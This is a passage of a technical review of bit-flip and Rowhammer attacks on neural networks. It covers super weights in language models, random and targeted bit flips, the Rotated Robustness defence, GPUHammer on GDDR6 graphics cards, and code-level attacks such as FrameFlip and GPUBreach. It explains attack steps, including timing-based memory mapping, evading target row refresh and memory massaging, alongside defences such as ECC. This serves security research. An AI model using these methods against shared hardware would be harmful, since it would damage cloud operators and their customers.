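| Weights set to zero | Average accuracy | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Perplexity on WikiText |
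|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.7 |
| one "super weight" | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.1 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not make a weight critical. The damage also shows in single predictions. The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% as the next word after "Summer is hot. Winter is". Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

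All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are in down projections, the last of three matrices in the feed-forward part of a block. The first two matrices expand the input, and their results are multiplied element by element. The down projection then shrinks the product back to the original width. The multiplication sometimes produces a very large value, and the super weight is the entry of the down projection that passes this value on. Most models had one to three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had six. Yu and colleagues list one in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 blocks, although they write that super weights always lie in an early layer.

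Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not move its super weights. An attacker could therefore find them in a published base model and expect them in the same place in a private fine-tuned version. Hong and colleagues found something similar for image classifiers.

Yu and colleagues removed weights, but flipping a single bit can have nearly the same effect. A BF16 weight of 0.8 has the exponent bits 01111110. Flipping the second of these bits from the left divides the weight by 2^64, leaving about 4 × 10^−20. This flip is harmless in an ordinary weight because the model loses only one small term among thousands. In INT8, the largest weight of a group is stored as 127, and flipping its sign bit gives −1, which is also close to zero. But a moderate increase in a weight does no harm. When Yu and colleagues slightly enlarged the super weights, average accuracy rose by a fraction of a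 percentage point.

### How the damage reaches every token

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand, and each position in the list is a channel. Every attention or feed-forward part reads a normalized copy of this list and adds its result to the original:

new list = old list + result of the part

This running sum is the residual stream. Since each part of the network only adds to it, a very large value written by one part stays there until a later part cancels it. The super weight produces such a value, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation and most other researchers call a massive activation. In Llama-7B, this activation stays the same size and in the same channel through the rest of the network, whatever the input text. Removing the super weight reduced this activation by 75%.

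*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through several models. In Llama-2-7B, the spike appears in the feed-forward part of the second block, where Yu and colleagues had located that model's super weight. A late block removes it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. The spike affects only a few tokens, mainly the first one in the text and some punctuation marks and line breaks. Almost any token causes the spike when placed first, because the first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention parts transform it in the same way every time.

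Normalization then turns the spike into something the model can use. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a list h of d numbers by its overall length:

normalized list = √d × h / ‖h‖

Suppose a list has 4,096 channels with values of about 1. Normalization leaves these values at about 1. If one channel rises to 2,000, normalization reduces it to about 64 and all the others to about 0.03, so the information the list held about its own token almost vanishes. For the few tokens with spikes, the resulting list is nearly the same in every text, and Sun and colleagues describe it as working like a set of extra parameters. Many attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to read, direct much of their attention to these tokens. Researchers call this an attention sink.

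Losing a super weight changes this fixed reference in every text, and attention can carry the change to all later tokens. This explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the super activation by hand, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. The super weight also acts on the other tokens, which may account for some of the rest. The attention sinks remained after the super weight was removed, so the accuracy loss cannot come from losing them.

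A flip that makes an ordinary weight enormous does harm more directly. The model applies the weight to every token, so a spike appears in every list where the weight's input is not close to zero. Normalization then suppresses the other channels in these lists, and later blocks receive almost the same input whatever the text is. The late blocks that cancel the usual spike do not cancel this one, because it has a different size and is usually in a different channel. If the spike's square exceeds the range of the number format, the computed length of the list is infinite, and dividing by it gives zero in every ordinary channel.

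### Later evidence on super weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal test on five models with known super weights, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in all five. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised it from 13 to about 48,000. They also ran 1,000 passages through this model, and the same nine weight positions caused the largest spikes every time, so the pattern does not depend on a single prompt.

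Their training experiments support the same conclusion. Retraining 4,096 high-ranking weights in OLMo-1B while freezing the rest lowered its accuracy on science questions from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Retraining 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this control only once.

They conclude that super weights are not universal, because zeroing two weights in each of five other models had no effect. The test does not support this conclusion, since they chose the largest weights in those models, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes and had already shown that large weights are mostly dispensable. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports massive activations in an early feed-forward part of one of the five models, Llama-3.2-3B, so a search for spikes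 might find a super weight there.

Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence that the importance of a few weights has limits. Wesel (2025) reports a small test of four such models in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*. All four had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text when he zeroed the suspected weights. Its three super weights were in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had already identified as critical. Splitting a model into experts may therefore help only if no single expert becomes indispensable. Removing Qwen3-MoE's super weights also reduced attention to the first token, which did not happen in the models Yu and colleagues studied.

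Researchers still disagree about how the spikes arise. Sun and colleagues attribute them to a feed-forward part that strongly amplifies inputs pointing in one direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer, and links them to that layer's normalization and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one input channel of the feed-forward part controls whether they appear, and that an explanation published earlier that year holds for only a few models.

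Language models can work without large activation spikes. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Adding a second normalization step after each part reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Such a model might depend less on single weights, but they did not test this by removing weights or flipping bits.

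### Random flips and single points of failure

Liu and Chen ran 500 random trials on an 8-bit OPT-125M, with about 200,000 bit flips in each. Perplexity passed 100, their threshold for collapse, in 26 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

Liu and Chen call a flip that causes a collapse on its own a single point of failure. They isolated such flips by replaying flips from failed trials individually, and they verified one in each of three models, always in the sign bit of a weight:

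| Model | Matrix with the flipped weight | Rank of the weight's input by peak size | Perplexity before / after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | feed-forward, third block | 2nd of 768 | 25.2 / 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | attention, second block | 1st of 4,096 | 5.2 / 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | feed-forward, second block | 1st of 3,584 | 6.1 / 428,000 |

Each of the three weights receives one of the largest inputs in its layer, as the error formula suggests. None is in a down projection, so they are not super weights in the sense of Yu and colleagues. In Llama-2-7B, the flipped weight acts before the spike exists, because attention comes first in each block and the spike appears in the feed-forward part. The flipped weight in Qwen2.5-7B also acts before the spike, which Sun and colleagues place in the fourth and fifth blocks. A weight can therefore become a single point of failure because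 of a large input unrelated to the massive activation. The flip might still do its damage by disturbing how the spike forms, but that would need a separate test.

### Rotating the activations

Liu and Chen's defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads large inputs over many channels. It multiplies the inputs X by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose Qᵀ. Since QQᵀ is the identity, the two cancel:

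XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

With two channels, the basic step of the rotation replaces the inputs a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and does the same to the weights. Suppose the inputs are 6 and 0 and the weights are 0.10 and 0.03, so the output is 0.6. After the rotation, both inputs are 4.24, the weights are 0.092 and 0.049, and the output is still 0.6. If a flip changes one weight by 1.28, the output error is 5.43 for either weight, whereas before the rotation it was 7.68 for the first weight and zero for the second.

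Repeating the step over larger and larger groups spreads a large input across more channels. In Llama-2-7B, the critical input peaked at 9.44. Spread over 4,096 channels, it contributes 9.44/√4,096, or about 0.15, to each. To save computation, the method mixes the channels with the largest inputs most thoroughly and the others less. The rotation removes the rare flips that do extreme damage, but it doesn't change the sum of the squared inputs, so if the scale factors stay similar, the average squared error from a random flip stays about the same.

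No protected model crossed the threshold in 1,000 random trials on each of four models. Liu and Chen also ran progressive bit search on eight models. Without protection, all eight passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, OPT-125M lasted 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted 99, while the other six survived all 100. Reproducing the three verified failures in the rotated models took 1,906 to 12,197 bit changes, but an attacker who looks for a different failure might need far fewer.

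The protection adds little overhead. On an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre graphics card, reading a prompt took 5% to 14% longer and generating a token took 0.5% to 10% longer. The extra data took up less than 0.6% of the model's storage.

Two comparisons support the idea that large inputs are the cause. In the first, QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers designed for compressing models, also prevented every failure in the random trials, although it was weaker against progressive bit search on the three smallest models. Any thorough mixing therefore seems to help. In the second, Liu and Chen kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned the channels at random. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of about 181,000, compared with 5.3 when the method mixed the right channels most.

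This evidence covers only 8-bit weights. If an exponent flip made a floating-point weight 10^38 times larger, dividing its input by 64 would hardly matter. The rotation also spreads a super weight's value over many stored numbers, so the rotation's success does not show how many collapses come from damaged super weights and how many from ordinary weights with large inputs.

### Where attacks find weak spots

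Damaging bit flips are often in a network's early layers. Guo and colleagues found many destructive bits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the feed-forward matrices of the first two blocks, and Galil and colleagues did the most damage to several image networks when they flipped signs only in the first layers. The single points of failure all lie in the first three blocks, and most of the known super weights are also in early blocks. An error that enters early also passes through more layers.

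The type of matrix has a less consistent effect. Yan and colleagues write that flips in the output layer reduce performance most, but in their table accuracy is lowest after flips in the feed-forward matrices, at 18%, compared with 24% for the output layer and 29% for attention. Oddly, perplexity is best after the feed-forward flips. Liu and Chen found one of their three failures in an attention matrix, so protecting only the feed-forward matrices would not prevent every failure.

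Scale factors and normalization parameters are vulnerable even without an unusual input, because each affects many values. Some compression methods create another vulnerable group by keeping the most important weights in 16 bits. Yu and colleagues found that SqueezeLLM, one such method, always keeps the super weights in FP16. This preserves accuracy but gives these weights exponent bits that an attacker could flip.

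### Are larger models harder to destroy?

Yan and colleagues report that smaller models are more vulnerable to bit flips. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had an accuracy of 4.8%, while one with 70 billion kept 58.4%. But the same number of flips corrupts about 47 times as large a share of the smaller model. The flips were also probably not random flips in 8-bit weights, since Liu and Chen randomly flipped more than 850,000 bits in the 8-bit weights of an even smaller model, and it almost always survived.

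Liu and Chen's random trials kept the share of flipped bits constant instead. The last column assumes that a single flip caused each failure:

| Model | Average flips per trial | Trials that failed | Flips per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 26 of 500 | 4 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 430 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 2.3 billion |
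| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 15.5 billion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 460 million |

Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times as often as Llama-2-7B and more often than the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Counts of one or two failures are too small to give precise rates, but the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models is clear. A fixed number of random flips affects a smaller share of a larger model's weights, but a fixed error rate causes more flips in a larger model. A model's design or training seems to matter more than its size.

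Size offers even less protection against flips chosen by an attacker. Liu and Chen tested unprotected models from 125 million to 14 billion parameters, and progressive bit search needed at most 18 flips on every one. Guo and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its number of destructive bits.

In removal tests, zeroing two super weights reduced OLMo-1B's accuracy on science questions from 61% to 27%, but OLMo-7B's only from 73% to 61%. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the smaller drop partly to the larger model's capacity. Yet OLMo-7B's perplexity rose 4,400-fold, more than the smaller model's. On the same questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to about 25% after losing one weight, and Llama-3-8B's fell to about the same level after losing three, although both models are at least as large as OLMo-7B.

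## 2025: Rowhammer reaches GPU memory

DeepHammer attacked networks in a computer's main memory, but large networks usually run on graphics cards (GPUs), which keep the weights in their own memory. The closest precedent for attacking that memory was a 2018 attack on phones, in which the built-in graphics processor hammered the memory it shared with the main processor. In 2025, Lin and colleagues introduced GPUHammer, the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. It ruined image classifiers running on the card with one flip each.

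Consumer and workstation graphics cards use GDDR memory, in chips placed around the processor, while the main data-centre accelerators use HBM, which is made of stacked layers of memory. The successful attack was on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 that cloud companies also rent out.

### Why graphics memory seemed out of reach

To hammer a row, a program has to alternate between accessing rows in the same bank, so it needs to know which banks and rows hold its data. On ordinary computers, privileged software can look up physical addresses, and researchers had used these addresses to work out how processors assign data to banks and rows. NVIDIA does not publish this mapping for its GPUs, and its cards hide physical addresses even from privileged software.

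Graphics memory is also slower to read, taking about 300 nanoseconds per request compared with about 60 for a processor's memory. At that speed, a simple hammering program managed only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, and it had to divide them among many rows to get past the memory's defences. That left fewer than 7,000 per row, while the most sensitive cell that Lin and colleagues eventually found needed about 12,300 to flip. The A6000 allows even less time, because it refreshes its memory every 23 milliseconds.

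The defences were undocumented. Researchers can study processor memory with test equipment, but no open equipment existed for GDDR6, and manufacturers solder the chips to the card. In the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, Gururaj Saileshwar, who led the work, compares the task to "hammering blind". The only sign of progress would be a flipped bit, and the team nearly gave up after repeatedly failing to produce one.

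### How the researchers overcame the obstacles

The researchers worked out the layout of the GPU's memory by timing accesses to it. Reading data from two rows of the same bank takes slightly longer than reading it from two different banks, because a bank must close one row before it can open another. The researchers also had to correct for some memory chips being farther from the processor than others, which made the timing differences less clear. Mapping a bank took about four hours. The map remained valid after a restart because the card's software kept placing very large blocks of data in the same physical locations.

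The attack hammered faster by using the card's ability to run thousands of operations in parallel. While one request was pending, others kept the memory busy. This raised the rate to about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the memory's limit of about 700,000.

The last obstacle was a defence that behaved like target row refresh (TRR). As in earlier attacks on processor memory, the researchers hammered more rows than the defence could track and synchronised the hammering with the refreshes, so the defence repeatedly missed the same rows. On a GPU, the difficulty was keeping many parallel operations synchronised without losing too much speed.

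Staying synchronised still slowed the hammering somewhat. In the final attack, each hammered row received about 16,000 activations per refresh round. Of the eight flips found, three needed 12,000 to 13,000 activations and five needed 15,000 to 16,000. Cells that needed slightly more activations would not have flipped, so the small number of flips may be due as much to the limited hammering rate as to the quality of the memory.

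### Eight flips in four banks

Lin and colleagues searched four memory banks for bit flips, spending about 30 hours on each. They found one flip in each of two banks and three in each of the other two. Every flip was in a different row. Six of the eight changed a 0 to a 1, which enlarges a floating-point weight if it happens in the top exponent bit.

The card has 384 banks, judging by the row sizes and counts in the paper, so the four the researchers searched make up about 1% of its memory. If the other banks are similar, the whole card has roughly 770 cells that this attack could flip. DeepHammer's test module had about 600,000 vulnerable cells in a twelfth as much memory. When Yao and colleagues reduced that number to about 600 in simulation, their attack worked on only two of four 8-bit networks. A floating-point network is an easier target for an attacker with few usable cells, because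 a single flip can ruin it.

### Five image classifiers in FP16

The researchers tested the flips on AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, the five ImageNet architectures that Hong and colleagues had attacked in simulation in 2019. The networks ran in PyTorch with FP16 weights.

The researchers used four of the six cells that flip from 0 to 1. With each cell, they made 50 attempts per network, moving the network's data by a random distance each time so that the cell held a bit of a different weight. The 50 attempts took about 30 minutes per network. The table gives the lowest accuracy reached in those attempts, counting only each network's first answer. D1, D3, B1 and B2 are the paper's labels for the four flips.

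| Network | Accuracy before | D1: top exponent bit | D3: top exponent bit | B1: lowest mantissa bit | B2: higher mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 56.66% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 72.22% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 77.20% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 69.88% | 69.84% |

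Each of the two flips in the top exponent bit reduced every network's accuracy to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing on ImageNet. These flips multiply an ordinary FP16 weight by 65,536. The two mantissa flips change a weight by at most about 0.1% and 6%, and neither lowered any network's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points, even in the worst of 50 attempts.

ResNet50's accuracy was 0.08% after one exponent flip and 0.02% after another, a difference too small to show that either flip is more harmful. All the accuracies in the table are multiples of 0.02%, which suggests that the researchers used 5,000 test images. If so, the network classified four images correctly after one flip and one image after the other.

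B2 and D1 also show that the effect of a bit flip depends heavily on the weak cell's exact location. Both flip the same bit of their byte in the same direction, but an FP16 weight occupies two bytes. B2 falls in the byte that holds only mantissa bits, while D1 falls in the byte that holds the sign and exponent.

### An attacker who cannot choose the weight

The attacker in this experiment left the choice of weight to chance. Moving the network's data changed which weight was stored at the weak cell, but the cell always held the bit at the same position within the weight, because PyTorch aligns FP16 weights to two-byte boundaries. An attacker who has recorded a cell's location and flip direction therefore knows in advance whether that cell can flip a top exponent bit.

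This puts GPUHammer's attacker between Hong and colleagues' surgical attacker, who can flip a chosen bit, and their blind attacker, whose flips are random. GPUHammer's attacker resembles a surgical attacker who does not know the network, whose flips do damage about 42% of the time in an FP32 version of VGG16. However, GPUHammer's attacker can flip only the few bit positions that have weak cells.

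Repeated attempts made up for the random choice of weight. With D1, each network's largest relative accuracy drop, averaged over the five networks, was 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. One ruined network and four intact ones would give an average of 20%, but if each attempt had a 42% chance of success, about two thirds of the networks should have been ruined after two attempts. The difference may be chance, since there were only five networks, or fewer weights may be vulnerable in FP16 than in FP32 because a flip multiplies them by a smaller factor. Some flips may also have failed, since the researchers found that the data around a weak memory cell affects how often it flips.

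The result shows that an attacker can destroy a floating-point network's accuracy knowing only the number format and roughly where the weights lie in memory. Progressive bit search, by contrast, requires the network's weights, gradients and sample pictures. The result doesn't extend to 8-bit weights, since Yao and colleagues found that 99% of single flips in 8-bit networks caused no visible loss of accuracy.

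The attacker still needs several tries, because the outcome of a single attempt depends largely on luck. Each new attempt requires the victim's data to move in memory, so on a real service the attacker might have to wait until the network restarts or loads again. They would also need a way to tell whether an attempt had worked, such as sending the service a few pictures.

### Why FP32 networks escaped

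Lin and colleagues tried the same attack on FP32 networks and did little damage, because none of their flips hit the top exponent bit, which is in the last of an FP32 weight's four bytes. D1 and D3, which hit the top exponent bit in FP16, must have fallen in the second byte, where they flip a mantissa bit and change the weight by at most about 0.2%.

Three of the eight flips, D1, D3 and B2, had the right position within their byte and the right direction. If each was equally likely to fall in any of a weight's four bytes, the chance that all three would miss the last byte was about 42%. It is therefore unsurprising that the networks escaped, and FP32 did not protect them. The researchers expect that searching more banks would find a suitable cell.

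BF16, the format in which Guo and colleagues found the most destructive bits in language models, would not have had this protection. Like FP16, it uses two bytes per weight and has its top exponent bit in the same place, so D1 and D3 would have hit that bit. GPUHammer did not test BF16 or a language model.

### What the attack assumes

The attacker must share the card with the victim. Lin and colleagues assume a cloud service where customers take turns on the card and their data stays in memory between turns. Each turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default, which covers about ten refresh rounds and is long enough to flip a bit. The attacker can run ordinary programs on the card but has no special privileges.

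The two customers' data must also be in the same memory bank, which some cloud arrangements prevent. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and the company's confidential computing mode reserves whole cards for one customer. The University of Toronto describes operators of shared cloud systems as the group most at risk, not people who use a card at home or in an office.

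Placing the victim's weights on a weak cell depends on the memory allocator. The attack assumes a memory manager from NVIDIA's RAPIDS project that is popular for machine learning because it is fast. This manager makes freed memory available to the next program that requests it, in units as small as 256 bytes. An attacker can therefore use the same kind of memory massaging as in DeepHammer, but with finer control than whole pages allow. NVIDIA's standard allocator takes longer to reuse freed memory, and Lin and colleagues did not test the attack with it.

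Finally, error correction must be off. It is off by default on cards like the A6000, and the researchers note that Amazon and Google let cloud customers turn it off. All eight flips were isolated, so ordinary SECDED error correction would have repaired them all.

### No flips on the A100 and RTX 3080

The researchers ran the same kind of search on four banks each of two other NVIDIA cards and found no flips. One was a cloud A100, a data-centre accelerator with HBM2e memory. The other was a laptop RTX 3080, which has GDDR6 memory like the A6000 but uses different memory chips.

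Lin and colleagues caution against treating these results as proof of safety. They tested only one card of each model, and sensitivity varies between individual chips and with conditions such as temperature. They explain on the project's website that testing more would be expensive because the memory is soldered in place, so each test requires a whole card, which can cost thousands of dollars.

The tests may also have missed vulnerable cards because the hammering was too weak. Most of the A6000's weak cells flipped only when the attack was near its limit, so a card with slightly sturdier cells would have shown no flips even if better hammering could cause them. Earlier laboratory tests on HBM2, a predecessor of the A100's memory, caused flips at around 20,000 activations. This shows that HBM is not immune to Rowhammer in principle, but the A6000 attack's 16,000 activations per row would have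 been too few. The A100's memory may also have a different defence that the tested hammering does not defeat.

Flips may have occurred on the A100 without anyone seeing them, because its memory has on-die ECC, which repairs single flips before a program can read the data. The newer H100 and RTX 5090 also have on-die ECC, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that they are unaffected for this reason. Lin and colleagues, however, write that on-die ECC probably hides single flips but that attacks causing several flips in one block might get past it.

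### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of ECC

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA in January 2025 and later told the large cloud companies. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and published advice for customers that July. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025) describes Rowhammer as an issue for the whole memory industry. NVIDIA added that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform, its design and the system settings.

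Its main advice was to enable system-level ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from seven families, from Volta to Blackwell, and that nobody was known to be using the attack at the time. Unlike on-die ECC, system-level ECC runs in the card's memory controller, and on GDDR cards an administrator has to switch it on.

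Operators may hesitate to use error correction because it takes up memory and slows programs down. The A6000 has no separate chips for the check bits, so it stores them in its ordinary memory. They use two bytes for every 32 bytes of data, which takes up 6.25% of the capacity, or 3 GB of the card's 48. Reading and writing the check bits also uses memory bandwidth. Lin and colleagues measured a bandwidth loss of up to 12%, and machine-learning programs from the MLPerf benchmarks ran 3% to 10% slower. They consider this a reasonable overhead for stopping the attack.

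They also suggest two ways to make the attack harder to set up. The card's software could place data in different physical locations on every run, which would force an attacker to map the memory again each time. A memory manager could also hold back freed memory or reuse it in random order, so an attacker could not predict where the victim's weights would go. The first measure might slow programs down, and the second might use more memory. Neither removes the physical flaw. Removing it would require a stronger defence in the memory itself, such as counting the activations of every row.

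ECC protected against GPUHammer because the attack never flipped two bits in the same block. The University of Toronto researchers warned in 2025 that attacks with more flips might overwhelm ECC. After Lin and colleagues defeated ECC on the same model of card, NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, according to a security bulletin from OSG (2026), a scientific computing network.

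## 2024 to 2026: destroying accuracy through program code

After an attacker flips a bit in a weight, the numbers in memory no longer match the ones the operator loaded. A checksum, a short value calculated from a block of data, can reveal the difference. Suppose four 8-bit weights are 5, 3, −2 and 7, which add up to 13. Flipping the sign bit of the first weight turns it into −123, and the sum becomes −115. *RADAR* (2021) describes a defence that derives a two-bit signature from the sum of each group of weights. While the network runs, the defence recalculates the signatures and compares them with securely stored copies. The fingerprints that Javaheripi and Koushanfar computed for sensitive layers work on the same principle.

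These checks cover only the weights, but a prediction also depends on the program that multiplies the weights by the inputs and adds the products. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 and receives the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The correct sum is 1.0. If a flipped bit makes the program stop after the first product, the sum is 0.5. The weights are unchanged, so their checksum still matches.

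### One bit in a shared mathematics library

Most machine-learning software uses a specialised library for matrix multiplication, and programs on the same machine can share one copy of it in memory. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented FrameFlip, an attack that changes a single bit in OpenBLAS, a library of this kind for ordinary processors.

The bit belongs to a conditional branch, a point where the processor tests a condition and either continues or jumps to another part of the program. On common processors, the instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit, so flipping that bit reverses the decision. The changed instruction is still valid, so the program can keep running.

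Li and colleagues searched for the most harmful branch in software by reversing 116 branches, one at a time, in copies of the library. They measured the accuracy of networks that used each copy and rejected changes that caused crashes or warnings. They then used Rowhammer to make the flip on a desktop computer with DDR4 memory. Simple two-sided hammering worked on this memory module, although target row refresh (TRR) is supposed to stop it, so better-protected modules may be harder to attack.

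| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 71.59% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 92.36% | 0.71% | 2.33% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-34 | 95.14% | 0.71% | 2.33% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-50 | 94.67% | 1.19% | 2.33% |
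| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.48% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 93.44% | 9.47% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 93.58% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 88.91% | 6.53% | 10.00% |

Li and colleagues say the scores are 0.00% because the flip makes the branch go the wrong way every time. This explanation is incomplete, because even a network that always gives the same answer would score about 0.1%.

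The same flips worked on very different networks. In Li and colleagues' list of the most harmful branches, nine of the 116 caused a relative accuracy drop of at least 88% in all ten cases. An attacker can therefore choose a branch by testing their own networks, without knowing the victim's architecture or weights. The flip also keeps working after retraining, whereas a list of harmful weight bits may become useless.

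The comparison of flip counts is less informative. Li and colleagues compare their single flip with 23 for DeepHammer and 11 for progressive bit search on ImageNet, but those counts are for 8-bit networks. Flipping a single weight bit was already enough to ruin many full-precision networks.

FrameFlip requires the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine and to know which library the network uses. The victim must also load the library as a separate shared file, because the attacker cannot reliably locate the bit if the developer builds the library into the network's own program. The attack works only on networks that run on ordinary processors under Linux or similar systems.

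### Networks compiled into programs

A compiler can turn a trained network into a program whose instructions contain the network's structure. The program can then run without PyTorch, for instance on phones or cloud servers. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) examined 16 of these programs, produced by two widely used compilers, TVM and Glow. Fifteen contained image classifiers and one contained an image generator.

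The researchers flipped bits in the code one at a time. They counted a bit as vulnerable if flipping it reduced a classifier to guessing, or drastically changed the generator's pictures, without crashing the program. Between 0.5% and 7.5% of the bits were vulnerable, with an average of nearly 17,000 vulnerable bits per program.

Quantization did not reliably reduce the number of vulnerable bits, because the flips changed the calculation instead of a weight. Quantization requires additional code, and ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 had 15,846 vulnerable bits after it, up from 8,091 in full precision. An attacker needs only one vulnerable bit, so GoogLeNet remained vulnerable even though its number fell from 23,136 to 11,588.

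The code is a much smaller target than the weights. The tested code for the full-precision ResNet50 is about 312,000 bits, while its 23.5 million weights take up about 750 million bits. A random flip would almost always hit a weight, so code attacks suit an attacker who can control where flips occur.

Chen and colleagues studied 60 flips by hand to see how they caused the damage. One changed the calculation that determines where each parallel part of the program writes its results, so all of them wrote to the same place. Another made every part skip its work. A third shifted stored results by two bytes. Each number takes up four bytes, so the program read halves of two neighbouring numbers as a single number. Mantissa bits ended up in the exponent, which can produce values as large as 100 million. These values dominate later sums, much as an enlarged weight does.

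### Finding vulnerable code without the weights

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's structure but has neither its weights nor its training data. To imitate this attacker, they trained ten networks of the same structure on random noise with arbitrary labels. They compiled these networks and looked for bits that were vulnerable in all ten.

About 70% of the bits the search found also ruined the victim network, compared with about 2% of randomly chosen bits. Training matters because trained networks rely on some inputs much more than others, so different trained networks are more likely to fail when the program skips the same step. The search averaged 41 hours per program, but the attacker can reuse the results against other networks with the same structure.

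The researchers then attacked nine of the programs five times each, using Rowhammer on a computer with DDR4 memory. They could flip 17,366 cells in the 256 MB of memory they searched. After each flip, they sent the network ordinary queries to see whether its answers had changed, and if not, tried another bit.

| Network | Dataset | Compiler | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average flips tried |
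|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 87.2% | 10.0% | 1.4 |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 84.8% | 10.0% | 1.4 |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 80.0% | 11.4% | 1.0 |
| DenseNet121 | MNIST | TVM | 99.1% | 11.2% | 1.2 |
| DenseNet121 | Fashion-MNIST | TVM | 92.5% | 10.6% | 1.2 |
| ResNet50, quantized | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 86.9% | 9.6% | 1.6 |
| GoogLeNet, quantized | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 84.6% | 11.2% | 1.4 |
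| DenseNet121, quantized | CIFAR-10 | TVM | 78.5% | 10.2% | 1.6 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | Glow | 78.8% | 10.0% | 1.4 |

The first flip was enough in 32 of the 45 attacks, and the most any attack needed was four. None of the attacks crashed the program. The average of 1.4 flips per attack includes flips that failed to do the intended damage, so it reflects how well the attacker could guess vulnerable bits more than how robust the networks were.

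Unlike DeepHammer, this attack does not require permission to read the victim's files, but the attacker must compile their own networks with the same compiler. Chen and colleagues suggest that scrambling the code during compilation could stop an attacker from producing a matching copy, unless the operator has published the compiled program.

### Overwriting a branch on a graphics card

Li and colleagues left open whether an attack on library code would work on graphics cards. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing one branch instruction on a graphics card can do similar damage, though it used a different method to make the change. The attack used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the card GPUHammer attacked in 2025, to gain write access to all of the card's memory. It then replaced a branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, with an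 instruction that does nothing.

The researchers used Rowhammer to gain access, then modified the cuBLAS library by writing directly to memory rather than by hammering it. The result therefore does not show that a single physical bit flip in cuBLAS could destroy a network's accuracy.

Harmful branches were hard to find by chance. Lin and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly chosen branches over 24 hours without finding one that ruined every network. They then narrowed down 5,436 candidates by ruling out large sections of code that did not affect AlexNet's accuracy. This took less than two hours, and the branch they found also ruined four other ImageNet networks:

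| Network | Running time | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.6% shorter | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| DenseNet161 | 2.9% shorter | 77.2% | 0.1% |
| VGG16 | 4.3% shorter | 72.2% | 0.1% |
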